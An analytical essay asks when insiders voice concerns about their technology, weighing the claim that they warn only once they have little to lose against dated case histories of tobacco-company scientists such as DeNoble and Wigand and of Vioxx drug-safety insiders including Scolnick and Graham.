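# When in Their Careers Insiders Voice Concerns About Their Technology

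## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Insiders are people who work or have worked on a technology and know things about it that outsiders do not. Tobacco scientists, drug-company doctors, bankers, social media engineers and AI researchers have all warned the public about products that they or their employers made. Several of the best known were senior, retired or rich when they spoke. The most familiar recent example is Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2025), ten years after selling the company his start-up.

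Cases like that have prompted the harsh claim that insiders warn once they have little left to lose by it. In the strongest version, they see the danger early but keep quiet while their pay and standing depend on the product. They speak when their money is safe and public opinion has turned, when a warning may even benefit them. The writer Maria Farrell made this case in an essay for The Conversationalist (2020) about technology executives who leave, repent and collect op-eds, book deals and think-tank funding. She asked why people should behave well from the start if they can "take the money, have their fun" and build a new career on repenting later. Meredith Whittaker organised Google employees against a Pentagon drone contract and left the company in 2019 (she says Google forced her out, Google says she chose to go). She was blunter about Hinton, calling his round of interviews an "autumn-years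 redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*.

If Farrell and Whittaker are right, outsiders can infer very little about whether people now working on a technology are worried when those people stay silent. But the two argue from a handful of prominent men, which introduces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we see are not typical of all cases. Reporters interview famous people, and fame usually takes decades. A 28-year-old with the same worry may have voiced it in public and been forgotten.

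Lists of whistleblowers show a different pattern. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. The median age at the first report was 44. At least 77% reported while they still had the job, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal (the range reflects cases with missing information).

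That doesn't refute the claim, though, because the term "whistleblower" can exclude people who suffered no consequences. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, defined a whistleblower as someone who, among other things, suffers for the disclosure. A wealthy retiree who gives a newspaper interview doesn't meet that definition. The lists behind the 30 cases were less strict, since at least 23% of the disclosures had little or no effect on the person's career, but lists of people known for suffering for their disclosures will always underrepresent those who didn't. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample leans towards well-known cases and contains only reports that succeeded. Testing the claim therefore requires dated case histories, since neither interviews with famous insiders nor lists of people who suffered for speaking out can settle it.

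### Rank, age, departure and money

"Late in a career" runs together four things that often come apart.

At least a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample were executives, most likely because executives have access to more information. So if senior people are overrepresented among those who warn, it may be because they knew more rather than because they felt safer. Senior people are also more likely to be listened to, which is a separate advantage.

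Older insiders have less of their careers left for an employer to damage, and blacklisting means little to someone who will never apply for another job. But they have also had longer to watch a technology develop, which could make them more worried about it regardless of the risk to their careers.

Leaving a job removes the threat of dismissal, and retiring also removes the need for a reference. The two are easy to confuse. Ross Lajeunesse, one of Farrell's examples, joined Google in 2008, became its head of international relations and left in 2019. He then published his criticisms while running for a Senate nomination, so he had left Google but was still building a second career.

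Financial security means being able to lose the job, and any pay still owed, without hardship. Leaving a job does not guarantee it, because a former employee may still have a lot of money at stake. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising a former employer. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned.

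The strong claim is that insiders keep quiet because of what they could lose by speaking. Under this claim, age and rank matter only as rough stand-ins for money and employment status, which makes it partly testable. If it is right, a 32-year-old whose shares are secure should speak sooner than a 60-year-old vice-president whose pension depends on the company's goodwill.

### Three dates

A person's age or wealth when they spoke doesn't by itself show whether they had been holding back. An engineer who warns the public at 64 may have first become worried at 63, while another who warns at 34 may have been worried since 26. The younger engineer looks brave but waited eight years, whereas the older one, who fits the stereotype of speaking up only late in a career, waited one.

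To tell them apart one needs three dates:

- **Concern formed:** when the person came to believe that the technology, or the organisation's handling of it, was seriously dangerous.
- **Internal voice:** when they first raised the concern with managers or colleagues inside the organisation.
- **Public disclosure:** when they first raised it with a regulator, a court, a legislature, the press or the public.

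The disclosure delay is the time between forming a concern and disclosing it publicly. Only this delay can show that someone withheld a concern, but it doesn't always do so, because some people spend it complaining to their managers. De Maria describes a Canadian nurse, Susan Ray, who spent part of her delay reporting a colleague's treatment of disturbed patients to people inside the hospital. When that failed, she went to the professional regulator. This pattern is common. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the final ones went outside.

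Other people spend the gap checking their suspicions. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 randomly chosen employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence or if it was serious. Someone with a suspicion but no proof has a decent reason to wait for a while.

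These distinctions limit what we can conclude from the existing numbers. At least 67% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This measures only the delay before the first report, and half of those reports were internal. A person who complained to a manager after a month and went public six years later would still count as having reported within a year.

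The date on which a concern formed is the hardest to establish. Often the only source is the person's own account, given years later. They may favor an early date to get credit for foresight, or a late one to avoid the question of why they said nothing. A dated memo or email is better evidence than a colleague's recollection, which is usually better than a memoir. Concern also tends to grow gradually, so for many people an accurate entry is a range of years.

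### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), is the source of the standard terms for what a dissatisfied insider can do. Exit means leaving without trying to fix things, voice means speaking up to get them fixed, and loyalty can make a person stay and fight when they might have left. Hirschman at first treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty got in the way, and voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money. He later wrote that this reasoning suited normal times, and that the American protests of 1970 over Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him of its limits.

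The losses an insider at a technology company risks through exit and voice vary. Exit can mean forfeiting unvested shares, and voice can mean dismissal. Someone who warns after leaving uses exit first and then voice. Hirschman called such people émigrés, who keep fighting from outside the place they left, and contrasted them with immigrants, who soon stop caring about it.

In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues that making it harder for people to leave helps produce collective action and voice. Schoppa writes about public services, not employers, so the analogy is loose. Still, it suggests that shares that tie people to a company might lead some of them to complain internally rather than stay quiet, as the strong claim implies they would.

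### Five explanations for a late warning

The strong claim is that the insider formed the concern early and withheld it because they had a lot to lose by speaking. This is one of at least five explanations.

A concern may also form late because the evidence came late. A drug's side effect may appear only after a large trial, and a capability only when someone builds the system that has it. An insider who speaks within months of such a result has not withheld a concern, even if they are late in their career.

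**Motivated reasoning**, judging evidence by what one would prefer to be true, can also delay a concern. The insider has the evidence but talks themselves out of it. Hirschman described this among emigrants to the United States, who have given up so much to get there that they feel a strong compulsion to like the place and put off admitting any qualms. Someone who has worked on a product for a decade has also given up a lot for it. Unlike an insider who withholds a concern, one who reasons this way could have truthfully said under oath that they were not worried.

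**Junior people may also have spoken without being heard.** The pattern would then reflect whom audiences paid attention to rather than how insiders behaved. De Maria cites research finding that managers tend to voice dissent to their superiors, while employees who lack rank, a trusted supervisor or a culture of free speech tend to voice it to their peers. Dissent among peers leaves fewer memos for historians to find. Whittaker says that the earliest critics were mostly women, particularly Black women and women of colour, whom others found easy to ignore. She points to Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised groups.

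To show that a famous warning merely repeated what juniors had already said, one has to find juniors who gave the same warning. Earlier critics of the same company do not automatically qualify. Gebru's paper and Whittaker's campaign concerned discrimination and military contracts, while Hinton warned about machines more intelligent than people.

Finally, **leaving may itself have changed the person's view**. Former employees have new colleagues, time to read, and no product deadline. They may also need to feel that leaving was right, which can add to their alarm even when it is sincere. Hirschman saw this in emigrants, who thought worse of their old country than ever after making sacrifices to leave it.

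Each explanation predicts a different paper trail.

| Explanation | Private documents | Internal complaints | Timing of the public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern withheld | Worry appears years before the warning | None, or early ones that the person let drop | Soon after a cost falls: shares vest, a pension is secure, a contract lapses |
| Evidence came late | No worry until the evidence exists | Start with the new evidence, from several ranks at once | Soon after a new finding, whatever the person's finances |
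| Motivated reasoning | The person saw the evidence and argued it away | None from the person, some from colleagues with less at stake | After the person's stake shrinks, with no new finding |
| Juniors unheard | The same worry in junior employees' messages | Early, from below, often to peers | Junior employees went public first, to little notice |
| Leaving changed the view | Sincere approval up to the departure | None from the person | Some time after the departure, with no new finding |

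Motivated reasoning and a change of view after leaving are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since both predict that people will have no record of concern while employed and will become worried later. One way to test them is to look at people who leave but keep their shares. If money was biasing their judgement, they should stay unworried until they sell, but if their old surroundings were, they should start to worry even while they hold the shares. All the explanations can also be partly true of one person, and different ones can apply to different people in the same company.

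### Wrongdoing and lawful risk

Most research on whistleblowing concerns wrongdoing, where somebody broke a rule. Fraud and safety violations were the most common types in Beri and Baker's sample. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. But in many warnings about technology, the product is legal and the company is doing what it said it would do, and the insider thinks the result will be terrible.

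Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give a hypothetical case on the border between the two. An AI company finds in a routine safety test that its new model, with a little coaxing, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and they doubt that an employee dismissed for telling the government would have any legal recourse. California's whistleblower statute, which they consider the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI companies, covers only disclosures about violations of law. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind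 likewise wrote that ordinary protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity".

The line can also move after the event. Bullock and Arnold recall that when the file-sharing service Napster began in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was breaking the law, and that courts at first found some of its successors legal before the Supreme Court intervened in 2005. Insiders should be judged by the situation at the time they had to decide.

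All this makes the three dates harder to interpret. Someone who finds forged accounts can usually name the week it happened, but someone who comes to think that a lawful product is dangerous is making a forecast. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the nature and timing of risks from powerful AI may be extremely hard to determine in advance, and that experts' assessments differ widely. There may be no moment of discovery, no obvious office to report to, and no court case that later makes the emails public. A lack of early documents is therefore much weaker evidence of a late concern when the product was legal than when prosecutors have searched the files. The short delays in fraud cases also can't be assumed to apply to AI, because someone who has only a forecast has more reasons, good and bad, to wait.

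### The record for each case

Comparing cases as different as a cigarette company and an AI lab requires the same facts about each person: the three dates and, at each date, the person's age, rank, wealth and contractual ties. These ties include unvested shares, non-disparagement agreements, confidentiality terms and pensions that the employer could still withhold. Many entries will stay blank, especially for wealth, but an empty field is better than a wrong one, as Beri and Baker also judged.

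The strong claim is about a change in an insider's circumstances, so testing it requires recording those circumstances at all three dates. An insider who had little money when the worry began and a fortune when they went public fits the claim well. The claim does not explain why an insider who was already rich and free to leave when the worry began still waited eight years.

De Maria recounts the case of Paul van Buitenen, which illustrates such an entry. Van Buitenen was an auditor in the European Commission's financial control directorate when he discovered fraud and mismanagement there in 1998. He used the official reporting channels and lost faith in them. That December he sent a 34-page letter, with 600 pages of supporting documents, to the president of the Green group in the European Parliament. The dates of the discovery, the internal report and the letter all fall within twelve months,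 and he was a serving, mid-ranking official throughout.

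## Tobacco company scientists

Tobacco is a good first test because many records survive of what its insiders believed in private. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s made thousands of internal documents public, and several former company scientists described under oath what happened and when. Some of their accounts can be checked against memos from the time.

Many people inside the tobacco companies believed early on that smoking kills. *Reengineering the Cigarette* (Schwartz, 1999) quotes a 1958 report by scientists from British American Tobacco (BAT) who had visited American and Canadian cigarette makers. With one exception, the people they met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, an attorney at BAT's American subsidiary Brown & Williamson, proposed admitting the health risks and competing to reduce them. Little came of the proposal, and Yeaman later became the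 company's chief executive. As late as 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

So a lack of evidence can't explain why tobacco insiders took so long to voice concerns. The question is why a few eventually did, and why they did it at that time.

### S. J. Green: a director's private doubts

In 1976 S. J. Green, BAT's head of research and a member of its board, wrote an internal essay on whether smoking causes disease. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality half a century ago* (Glantz, 2026) reprints part of it. Green thought that lawyers had taken over the question. Companies denied in general that smoking caused disease so that no individual smoker could win damages, and they worked on safer cigarettes "while denying strenuously the need to do so". He concluded that smoking raises the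 rate of certain diseases in certain groups of people. But he also thought that population statistics could not prove what had injured a particular smoker, so he did not accept the whole case against the industry.

*Big tobacco faces new legal threat from employees given free cigarettes*, by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, quotes a 1980 BAT memo in which a Dr Green wrote that people who smoke because they cannot stop "can no longer be said to make an adult choice." In 1996 BAT's chief executive was still denying that the company had internal research proving that smoking is addictive.

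Green was about as senior as a scientist can be, and he used his rank to argue internally, but the company's public position didn't change. PBS's guide to the leaked documents says he ultimately broke with the industry over health, but it gives no date and cites no public statement, so only the start of his delay can be dated. Glantz, a medical professor in California, had published Green's essay in a book by 1996, twenty years after Green wrote it.

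### Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele: the paper that never appeared

Victor DeNoble was far more junior when he joined Philip Morris in April 1980. He had finished his doctorate in experimental psychology in 1976 and then held two research fellowships. The company hired him to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, and to help find a substitute for nicotine that rewarded the brain in the same way without straining the heart, as he recounts in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble*, from the US government's later lawsuit against the company. He took the job because he thought it could make cigarettes safer. Paul Mele worked with him on all the laboratory's projects.

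In their main experiment, DeNoble's team put a rat in a chamber with two levers. One did nothing, and the other pumped nicotine into the rat's vein. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more over time and kept pressing it. When the researchers cut the dose, the rats pressed it more often. Earlier studies had used food to encourage the rats, so it was unclear whether they were working for the food or the nicotine. DeNoble's team managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen.

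They then found that nicotine was rewarding because of its action in the brain. Rats given mecamylamine, a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not dose themselves, but rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects elsewhere in the body, kept doing so.

In other experiments, rats built up a tolerance to nicotine, and nicotine combined with acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, had a stronger rewarding effect than the sum of the two chemicals' separate effects. But rats behaved normally when the researchers took the nicotine away, which suggested that they were not physically dependent on it. DeNoble testified that the withdrawal study was the only one his managers encouraged him to publish.

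DeNoble testified that nicotine was only a weak reinforcer in rats, and that he had written memos telling managers that self-dosing alone does not prove addiction. Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* therefore overstated the team's conclusion when it reported that they had found nicotine addictive five years before the US surgeon general did. But DeNoble did consider self-dosing a hallmark of drugs that people abuse, and outside experts told the newspaper that the study would have been the first and best of its kind.

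In autumn 1982, DeNoble asked for permission to publish the lever experiment. The company agreed in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper and scheduled it for September. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. Philip Morris denied in 1994 that it had suppressed the results, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), but the journal's editor confirmed that the company had forced the withdrawal. In a memo from the summer of 1983, quoted by Schwartz, the company's outside lawyers warned that publishing nicotine research "clearly seems ill-advised from a litigation point of view".

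On 5 April 1984 a manager told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. When he went back the following week to open a safe, the cages and all the data were gone. The company offered him a lesser job, a cash settlement, or his salary while he looked for work elsewhere, and he took the salary.

DeNoble had also signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date when he joined. In March 1985, by then working for a drug company, he asked Philip Morris for permission to publish, and it refused. In 1986 he and Mele sent two papers to the journal anyway and presented the tolerance results at a scientific meeting in St Louis. A company lawyer wrote that this breached the agreement. They gave another talk in Washington that August, and in September the lawyer threatened action. DeNoble, who says he was frightened, withdrew the lever paper for the second time. The other paper, on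 where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press.

DeNoble did not behave at all as the strong claim predicts. He tried to publish while he worked for Philip Morris, and he began defying its lawyers two years after it closed his laboratory, with most of his career ahead of him. If his concern was that the company was hiding results, it probably formed around July 1983, less than three years before the St Louis talk. The company's dated letters support this part of his account. The talks were about rats and did not accuse Philip Morris of anything, which helps explain why hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Of the five explanations for late warnings, the one that fits best is that junior staff spoke but were not heard.

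DeNoble then stayed quiet until about February 1994, when investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted him. He told them he was under a secrecy agreement. In March the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, disclosed the study at a hearing chaired by the congressman Henry Waxman, who then released it. DeNoble and Mele testified to Waxman's subcommittee on 28 April. By most accounts Philip Morris waived the agreement under pressure from the subcommittee, although DeNoble did not mention this in his court testimony. By then DeNoble was a behaviour analyst for the state of Delaware, eighteen years past his doctorate and far from retirement.

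### Jeffrey Wigand: salary, health insurance and a second secrecy agreement

Among tobacco insiders, Jeffrey Wigand best fits the idea of a withheld concern. He had spent 25 years in the healthcare industry when he became Brown & Williamson's vice-president for research in January 1989, at $300,000 a year. Most of the dates come from his *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007). He was testifying for a bill to protect whistleblowers, so he had a reason to stress fear over other motives.

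Wigand's doubts began in his first year. In September 1989 research managers from across the BAT group met in Vancouver and talked openly about addiction and disease. An in-house lawyer who had not attended cut the minutes from twelve pages to two and a half, removing that discussion. In January 1990 BAT's lawyers told the scientists that an attorney would review all their research communications. Wigand says that after a year he was "in a quandary as to what to do with what I knew".

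He stayed three more years. He had a mortgage and two young daughters, one of whom had a serious medical condition and needed good insurance. He had also seen how the industry's lawyers went after defectors. He told Congress that he would probably have come forward in 1990 if someone had guaranteed his family's protection.

Wigand complained internally. He says he argued many times with the company's president, Thomas Sandefur, about marketing to young people and about lawyers interfering in science. In August 1992 he received a draft government report that classed coumarin, an additive, as a carcinogen. The company had removed it from cigarettes but not from pipe tobacco. Sandefur refused to remove it because sales would suffer, and Wigand put his objections in a memo. The company fired him in March 1993, and he says the dispute over coumarin was the reason.

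The severance deal gave him two years of salary and health cover. In September 1993 Brown & Williamson sued him for telling another employee what he had earned, and stopped his salary and health cover. It restored them only when he signed a stricter secrecy agreement that barred him from discussing the company's inner workings unless one of its lawyers was present or had vetted what he would say. He signed because of his daughter's medical care, and because he could not do without the money, though it was modest for an executive.

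Early in 1994 CBS paid Jeffrey Wigand $12,000 to interpret leaked Philip Morris papers about fire-safe cigarettes, which he could do without discussing his former employer, Brown & Williamson. When congressional staff asked for his help, he told them he would need a subpoena, and he reported the contact to Brown & Williamson, as his confidentiality agreement required. He then received two anonymous phone threats against his daughters. In April he watched Thomas Sandefur, Brown & Williamson's chief executive, testify to Congress with other tobacco executives, and in May he began secretly advising the FDA.

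A little over four years passed between Wigand's concern and his first disclosure to a regulator, and about six passed before the public heard it. He recorded an interview with CBS in August 1995, but the network shelved it after Brown & Williamson threatened to sue. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reported that in November he gave a deposition in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, and that a judge sealed it. The Wall Street Journal obtained and published the deposition in January 1996, and CBS's 60 Minutes then broadcast the interview.

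These dates give the strong claim some support. Wigand's two years of severance, counted from his dismissal, would have run out around March 1995, five months before his CBS interview. He doesn't mention the severance, and attributes his decision to company documents he read that year. But he doesn't seem to have waited until he had little to lose. He had gone to the FDA while the severance was still due, and speaking to CBS was still risky. The company sued him again, he lived with armed guards, and his marriage ended. By June 1997 he was teaching high school science and living on $30,000 a year, according to Frontline, a PBS documentary series.

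### William Farone and Ian Uydess

William Farone looks more like the stereotype. He joined Philip Morris in 1976 and within about a year was director of applied research, managing 150 people. His main job was to make cigarettes less harmful. At a Montreal trial, he testified that among the company's scientists "there was no controversy" over whether smoking caused cancer, according to *Day 125 William Anthony Farone* (2013), a blog report of the hearing. Philip Morris fired him in 1984, after withdrawing a promotion that would have put him in charge of all its 600 scientists. A company lawyer later described him to Schwartz as a bitter ex-employee with a motive to fabricate.

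Farone started a consulting firm that won multimillion-dollar projects, and he stayed out of the tobacco debate for nine years. He began talking in December 1993, when he was about 53 and owned his own business. He had not depended on Philip Morris for income since 1984, so a change in his finances can't explain the timing. An FDA investigator who was cold-calling former Philip Morris employees phoned him that month. Farone agreed to explain how cigarettes worked and thought he was revealing nothing that wasn't already in the public literature. The executives' testimony the following April made him angry enough to go further, and in 1995 he agreed to put his name to a statement.

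How long he withheld a concern depends on what the concern was. If it was the dangers, which he had known about since the 1970s, he withheld it for about seventeen years. But he never objected to controlling the nicotine in cigarettes, and told the FDA it was a sensible way to cut tar while keeping smokers satisfied. He turned against the companies because of their denial under oath, and he acted on that almost at once. His memory for dates is also imprecise. He told Schwartz that by the April hearing he had "just spent a year" briefing the FDA, but the first call had come only four months earlier.

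There is less evidence about Ian Uydess, who left Philip Morris in 1989 after eleven years. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Tobacco Execs* covered the affidavits by him and Farone that the FDA released in March 1996. Uydess stated that the company routinely adjusted nicotine levels, and that he and a number of other scientists had not shared its executives' public view of addiction. If he already disagreed with the executives when he left, he did not say so publicly for at least six years.

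| Scientist | Concern formed | Internal voice | First disclosure outside | Public under own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | By 1976 | 1976 essay | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeNoble, with Mele | About July 1983 | Requests to publish, 1982–85 | Scientific meeting, spring 1986 | Congress, April 1994 |
| Wigand | About January 1990 | By August 1992, probably earlier | FDA in secret, May 1994 | Leaked deposition, January 1996 |
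| Farone | 1970s | Safer-cigarette work, 1976–84 | FDA in confidence, from December 1993 | FDA statement, 1995 |
| Uydess | Probably by 1989 | Unknown | FDA affidavit, early 1996 | March 1996 |

### What ended the silence

DeNoble, Farone and Wigand all began helping the FDA within about six months of each other, although they had left the industry as much as nine years apart. By then one was a state employee, one owned a business and one was a dismissed executive on severance. If career stage had determined when they began helping, their start dates should have been further apart.

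Before the FDA investigated tobacco, company scientists had no obvious official to tell about their concerns. Kessler (2004), in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler*, recalled that when a colleague first suggested regulating tobacco, he looked at the man as if he were crazy. The FDA began looking into it informally in 1992 and opened a formal investigation on 28 February 1994. The law required the agency to show that companies *intended* nicotine to affect the body, and the best evidence of that was inside the companies.

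The FDA also made it less dangerous to talk. Some informants were so nervous that Kessler knew them only by code names. He did not rely on what they told him until his staff had confirmed it from other sources, so informants could help without testifying. Wigand, for instance, suggested looking for patents on high-nicotine tobacco, and the FDA's librarian found a Brazilian one for a Brown & Williamson plant called Y-1. The company told the FDA in May 1994 that it had not bred tobacco to control nicotine, but admitted in June, when faced with the evidence, that it had.

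Congress supplied publicity, and the 14 April hearing gave both Wigand and Farone a reason to do more. But Congress's interest did not last, and by July 1995 Waxman was telling the House that Congress had apparently stopped investigating (Congressional Record, 1995).

States were suing the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating smokers, and Mississippi could compel Wigand to testify despite any secrecy agreement he had signed. A Kentucky court ordered that he be held in contempt if he testified, but he did so anyway. He doesn't credit any whistleblower law with protecting him, and later laws limiting secrecy agreements came too late to help. Brown & Williamson dropped its case against him on 20 June 1997 because the attorneys general of 39 states threatened to abandon a $368 billion settlement with the industry if it didn't.

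Merrill Williams, a paralegal filing clerk with much less standing than any of the scientists, smuggled the documents out of Brown & Williamson. Glantz recalled in *Stubbing out the truth* (1996) that a box of 4,000 pages reached his office on 12 May 1994, with "Mr Butts" as the only return address. Wigand read the papers in June 1995 and found that they matched what he had seen at the company. They included reports that the company had refused to show him. He recorded his interview two months later.

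These cases don't show how many other tobacco scientists shared the concern but kept it to themselves. The FDA was calling people who had already left, and all four informants whom Kessler named were former employees. DeNoble, Mele, Farone and Uydess were four of about 600 scientists at Philip Morris in 1983. Some of the others may have known little about nicotine's effects, because the company sent DeNoble's reports only to directors and those above them. But if Farone is right that the scientists did not dispute the link between smoking and cancer, hundreds of them knew about it and did not say so publicly.

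## Drug safety: Vioxx, Avandia and the marketing-fraud cases

Unlike cigarette companies, which could keep most of their research to themselves, drug companies have to give their trial results to a regulator. The insiders who know about a dangerous drug therefore usually include government scientists as well as the company's own. In 2000, people in both groups began to worry about the same trial of the painkiller Vioxx.

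### Merck's scientists and Vioxx

Merck launched Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. It relieved pain no better than older drugs such as naproxen, but it was easier on the stomach. The older drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can make the stomach bleed, but it also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, so it was less likely to cause stomach bleeding but did nothing to prevent clots.

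Merck's scientists were discussing heart attacks by November 1996. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford researcher who reviewed company documents for a Senate Finance Committee hearing in 2004, testified that nobody yet knew Vioxx might cause heart attacks. They worried that the drug would look bad in a trial against a painkiller that helped prevent them. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes emails from February 1997. Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, wrote that if trial patients could not take aspirin, they would have more clots, which would "kill the drug". His colleague Alise Reicin suggested leaving out people with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

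Berman, a pharmacologist, believes that Merck knew of the danger while it was promoting Vioxx. The emails came out in lawsuits by patients, whose lawyers had no reason to pick reassuring ones. Even at face value, the early emails show that people were worried about a trial result, not that they believed the drug harmed patients. That belief had a firmer basis by April 1998. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty told the same hearing that Merck's scientists knew by then that Vioxx also disabled one of the blood vessels' main defences against clots.

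The FDA's reviewer also saw a hint of the problem before the agency approved Vioxx. In six-week studies, clots were more frequent in patients taking the drug than in those taking a placebo. She wrote that settling the matter would take a larger database, and the agency approved the drug without one.

The larger trial, called VIGOR, randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems. But Merck's researchers and their academic co-authors, who published the results in November 2000, reported heart attacks in 0.4% of the Vioxx group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. They left out three other heart attacks on Vioxx. The journal's editors later calculated that including these raised the risk on Vioxx from 4.25 times the risk on naproxen (equivalent to 17 heart attacks against 4) to 5 times (20 against 4). The editors said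 at least two of the Merck authors had known about the missing cases. The authors replied that including them would not have changed their conclusions.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck told the public that naproxen was preventing them. But on 9 March 2000, after seeing the data, Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories, had emailed colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". In January 2001 he told the chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen explained the whole difference. That August, Morrison wrote that the company's analysis seemed like "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

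Others at Merck tried to keep such judgements out of the record. In 2001, Reicin pressed a colleague to change his view of a patient's death "so that we don't raise concerns", according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*. Merck later reported the cause as unknown.

Merck sent the VIGOR trial data to the FDA in June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, and any doctor could read the published article. The opinion Merck's scientists held of the data would have helped doctors decide whether to believe the naproxen explanation, but the scientists kept it inside the company.

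Scolnick joined Merck in 1985 and left in 2002, while Vioxx was still on sale. If only fear for his job had kept him quiet, he would have been expected to speak up then, but the public learned of his doubts through litigation, including videotaped testimony that a jury watched in 2005. The strength of those doubts is also unclear. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) reported that both the heart risk and the FDA's push for safety warnings had upset him. The emails don't show whether he talked himself out of his doubts or stayed loyal to a company he had helped to run for 17 years.

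A placebo-controlled trial ruled out the naproxen explanation. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon and found that it doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that this meant 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients, and that over 80 million people had taken the drug. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004.

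### David Graham at the FDA

Seven weeks later David Graham told the Senate that the FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". He had spent his whole 20-year career at the agency and was associate director for science and medicine in its Office of Drug Safety. He was senior, but his office could not restrict a drug and had to persuade the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx.

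In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham dates his concern to the publication of VIGOR in November 2000. He then began a study that took nearly three years, which supports that date to within about a year. He and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente searched the records of 1.39 million patients and compared 26,748 who took Vioxx with 40,405 who took Celebrex, a rival drug. High doses of Vioxx increased the risk of heart attack and sudden death 3.7-fold, and lower doses increased it 1.5-fold.

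Graham finished the main analysis in early August 2004 and planned to present it at a conference in France that month. He testified that managers pressed him to soften his conclusions and threatened to stop him presenting. At a meeting on 22 September, one manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Steve Galson, the head of the FDA's drug centre, described the emails between Graham and his supervisors as ordinary scientific review, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*.

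Graham's disclosure delay was therefore nearly four years, but he spent most of it measuring the risk. Merck could have run a trial designed to answer the same question. Berman reports that the company discussed one in 2000 and saw no "compelling marketing need" for it.

Graham's famous testimony attacked his own employer, the FDA, rather than warning about Vioxx, which was already off the market. He also named five other drugs that he thought needed urgent attention. This made the testimony risky for him in a way that the study had not been. In October he had asked the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that defends whistleblowers, for help because he feared dismissal. According to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, the group's legal director said that FDA managers then called anonymously to discredit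 Graham. The FDA admitted that an employee had contacted the group but denied knowing about the calls beforehand. Mother Jones interviewed Graham three months after the hearing and reported that he could not afford to lose his job and had just moved his family to a new house.

As a civil servant, Graham had legal protection that Merck's scientists lacked. A 1978 law had set up a federal office to investigate retaliation and a board to rule on it. But federal whistleblowers usually lost their cases. According to Graham's notes, his colleague Andrew Mosholder, who had concluded that children should not take most SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, asked for his name to be taken off a textbook chapter in case it provoked his managers. Graham also had the support of Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate committee, who publicly warned the FDA not to retaliate.

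The strong claim doesn't fit well with the comparison between Graham and Scolnick. Graham needed his salary and spoke while his managers were trying to stop him, whereas Scolnick, who outranked almost everyone at Merck, stayed quiet even after he left. But Graham's pay never depended on sales of Vioxx, and his job was to look for harm. The claim may hold up better if it is about what people are paid to notice rather than when they feel safe.

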